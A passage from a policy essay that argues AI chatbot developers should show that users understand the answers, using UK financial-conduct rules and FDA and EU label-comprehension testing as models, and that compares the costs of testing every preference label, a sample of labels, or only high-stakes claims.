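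The UK's Consumer Duty, in force since July 2023, covers nearly everything that a financial firm tells its retail customers, including conversations as well as fixed texts such as leaflets. The Financial Conduct Authority's *PRIN 2A.5 Consumer Duty* requires firms to communicate in ways that customers are likely to understand and that equip them to make properly informed decisions.

Firms must test communications "where appropriate". They should consider how important the customer's decision is, how many people the message could affect, and how much harm a misunderstanding could cause. Urgency can be a reason not to test a message before sending it. The rule sets no sample size or pass mark, which makes it easier than the leaflet standard to apply to a chatbot, but also easier to satisfy with a token effort.

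In a one-to-one conversation or "other interactive dialogue", the firm must, where appropriate, ask whether the customer understands. That wording could well cover a bank's chatbot, although the rule does not mention chatbots. Teach-back, in which customers explain the information in their own words, would give better evidence of understanding than customers saying that they understand.

The FCA's *Consumer understanding* (2026) examined how firms were meeting the duty, partly through a survey of 38 firms in September 2025. Several firms relied on sales figures or a lack of complaints as evidence that customers understood, which the regulator says "does not provide reliable assurance". It found that testing was often superficial, undocumented or never repeated. One firm did much better by testing new product communications on vulnerable customers and rewriting them until people correctly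 recalled at least 80% of the key points.

Usage figures and positive ratings are similar evidence to sales and a lack of complaints. If sales and a lack of complaints are not enough to show that customers understand a savings account, it is hard to see why usage and ratings should be enough to show that people understand an AI's advice about chest pain.

### The case for a requirement

Two research groups discussed earlier have called for more evidence from people, though neither proposes a rule about the word "helpful". Bean and colleagues recommend systematic testing with diverse, real users before companies release medical chatbots to the public. They address this recommendation to policymakers and regulators as well as developers. They suggest starting with written scenarios and moving to more realistic conditions once models succeed. Balepur and colleagues want developers to train and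 evaluate models on what happens when people use an answer. Both groups had found that measures that took less effort poorly predicted how people would do.

A requirement would go further than either proposal. One argument for it is that people rarely notice their own misunderstandings. Customers can usually punish a company for a bad product by complaining or leaving, but someone who confidently misreads a dose does neither, so competition gives developers little reason to fix the problem. Regulators oversee medicine labels partly because buyers cannot judge the labels unaided.

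The harm also falls unevenly. In the prescription-label study, patients with low literacy were the most likely to misunderstand a label. The FCA cites research that one UK adult in seven has literacy skills at or below the level expected of a child aged 9 to 11. An average score can hide how well these readers understand. Requiring evidence that covers them would make developers look for a problem they could otherwise miss unintentionally.

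One objection is that nobody requires such tests for health websites, books or advice from friends. If the rule applied only to AI, developers might make their chatbots refuse medical questions, and people would turn to other untested sources. This objection is serious against a rule that bans untested answers, but weaker against a rule about claims, under which a company could still offer the chatbot but would need evidence before telling the public that it helps people understand their health. The test could also include a group that uses whatever sources it normally would, as the Oxford study did, to compare the chatbot with what people would otherwise use.

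### Five objections

Cost is the most familiar complaint. When the FDA published its guidance, experts expected companies to need significantly larger and more expensive studies, according to Pink Sheet's *Label Comprehension Guidance May Improve Switch Outlook*. But paying participants costs little compared with developing AI. The Oxford study paid 1,298 people £2.25 each, or about £2,900 in total, and Balepur and colleagues spent $4,000 on their participants. Staff time, expert answer keys and recruiting people who read poorly would cost far more, which matters most to small developers. The UK scales the duty to the firm's size. One small company in the FCA review tested its two most important communications every two weeks with three to five recent customers, which is too few to support a percentage but enough to find a sentence that everyone misreads.

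Frequent releases are harder to deal with. The EU leaflet rules require a new consultation only when a leaflet changes significantly, and let a company rely on tests of similar leaflets. A developer could do the same by keeping a bank of questions and retesting when a new model's answers to them differ in substance. But significant changes are harder to recognize in a chatbot than in a leaflet. A company can compare two versions of a leaflet line by line, and under the guideline, participants should see the exact colors and paper that patients will get. A chatbot's users will never see the exact answers that participants read, and an update may alter millions of answers slightly. A chatbot's test result can therefore only describe a range of answers, and a developer would need to draw a fresh sample after each major release. The sample could be small when automatic checks find little change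 in facts and wording, though the developer would first need to validate those checks against tests with people.

Many questions also have no answer key, such as how to tell a parent about a divorce or whether to leave a job. Balepur and colleagues acknowledge that success is hard to define for subjective tasks, and suggest bringing in experts, such as teachers when the aim is learning. For much of what people ask chatbots, even experts would not produce a meaningful comprehension score. The sensible response is for developers to limit their claims to what they tested. A company that has tested whether users understand its advice about medicines can say so, and can describe users' opinions of its relationship advice as opinions. Open questions often also involve facts that can be tested, since someone leaving a job may need to understand what happens to their pension.

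Some users want a task done without an explanation. A person who asks for a translated email does not need a grammar lesson, and the programming students described earlier preferred the tool that left them knowing less about their own code. It would be a mistake to require evidence of understanding for every completed task, but users still need to understand some things about the tasks they delegate. If an AI agent cancels someone's insurance, the person should know that they are no longer covered and from what date. Similarly, the FDA says only a label's major messages about safe and effective use need testing. An AI agent's major messages would be what it did in the user's name, what that commits the user to, and what the user still has to do.

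The last objection is that developers would write for the test, for example by leaving out a difficult warning such as the one about kidney disease. The leaflet rules already solve much of this problem, because companies have to define the key facts before the test and pass each question separately. An answer without the kidney warning would fail the kidney question, however well people understood the rest. Developers could still neglect facts that aren't on the list, so somebody independent should choose the key facts and change some of them between tests. The FCA also points out that too much detail can stop customers from making effective decisions, so some of what developers cut may be no loss.

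### Three ways to set the requirement

A requirement could apply to every preference label, to a sample of them, or only to claims where misunderstanding could cause serious harm.

If every label required evidence, developers could train a model on a vote only if readers had also taken a comprehension test on both answers. At $1 a reading, the rate Planorama paid for a question, the 200,000 readings estimated earlier for 10,000 pairs would cost $200,000, and many of the labels would still be wrong. Using 100 readers per answer instead of ten would make the labels much more reliable but raise the bill to $2 million. A large company could afford that for one narrow subject. The requirement would make little sense for jokes, poems or translated emails, because people choose between those for reasons other than comprehension.

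Testing a sample is much cheaper because no single pair needs a reliable label. Suppose the developer draws 5,000 random pairs from its factual and advice questions. For each pair, one person reads the answer that won the vote, another reads the answer that lost, and both take the same one-question test. The developer then compares the two groups' average scores. This takes 10,000 readings, or about $10,000 in payments, and can reliably detect a gap of a little under three percentage points.

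If readers of the winning answers do better, the votes carry some information about comprehension. If they do worse, training on those votes is likely to make the chatbot harder to understand, and the developer should change the labels or add a separate reward. If the result is close, the developer should not present the votes as evidence of understanding. Balepur and colleagues similarly propose collecting evidence from real use only for selected cases.

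The sample is drawn from the data that trained the chatbot, so it doesn't test the answers the finished chatbot gives. It also provides little evidence about rare questions. If one pair in a thousand concerns a dangerous drug combination, a random sample of 5,000 will contain about five such pairs.

Requiring evidence only for high-stakes claims addresses both weaknesses. A company that says its chatbot helps people decide when to seek emergency care would have to test the finished product on that task, with people asking in their own words. The FCA's factors are a reasonable way to decide which claims are high-stakes, and the FDA's method offers a way to judge the results. With a target of 80%, a study would need about 470 people to have a good chance of passing if the true rate is 85%, and about 110 if it is 90%. Showing the same for people with low literacy would require the same number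 of additional participants from that group.

A company could avoid such a rule by not making the claim. It could call its chatbot a general assistant, not mention health, and still let people ask about their symptoms. The regulators' rules are harder to avoid because the FDA's depends on what a company sells and the FCA's on what a firm communicates. A rule for AI could likewise apply when a company's own records show that many people use its chatbot for medical, legal or financial decisions, regardless of how the company advertises it.

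| Option | What it can support | Rough payments to readers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every preference label | Training directly on comprehension | $200,000 to $2 million per 10,000 pairs | Wasteful where comprehension is not the aim |
| A random sample of labels | A statement about how far votes track comprehension | About $10,000 per check | Says little about rare questions or the finished chatbot |
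| High-stakes claims only | A specific claim about the finished chatbot | Hundreds of people per claim, at higher pay for longer sessions | Leaves ordinary answers untested and needs a definition of high stakes |

The second and third options work well together, and the cost of both is modest for a company with millions of users. The sample would show developers whether their everyday training data raises or lowers comprehension, while the tests of high-stakes claims would protect the people with the most to lose. Testing every label makes more sense in research on particular subjects, at least until someone shows that a model trained on tested labels leaves people better informed than one trained on votes.

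A first version of the rule could require only disclosure. A company that calls its chatbot helpful for health questions would have to publish whom it tested, which facts it asked about, and how people with low literacy scored. Regulators could set pass marks later, once they had enough results to know what a good chatbot can achieve.
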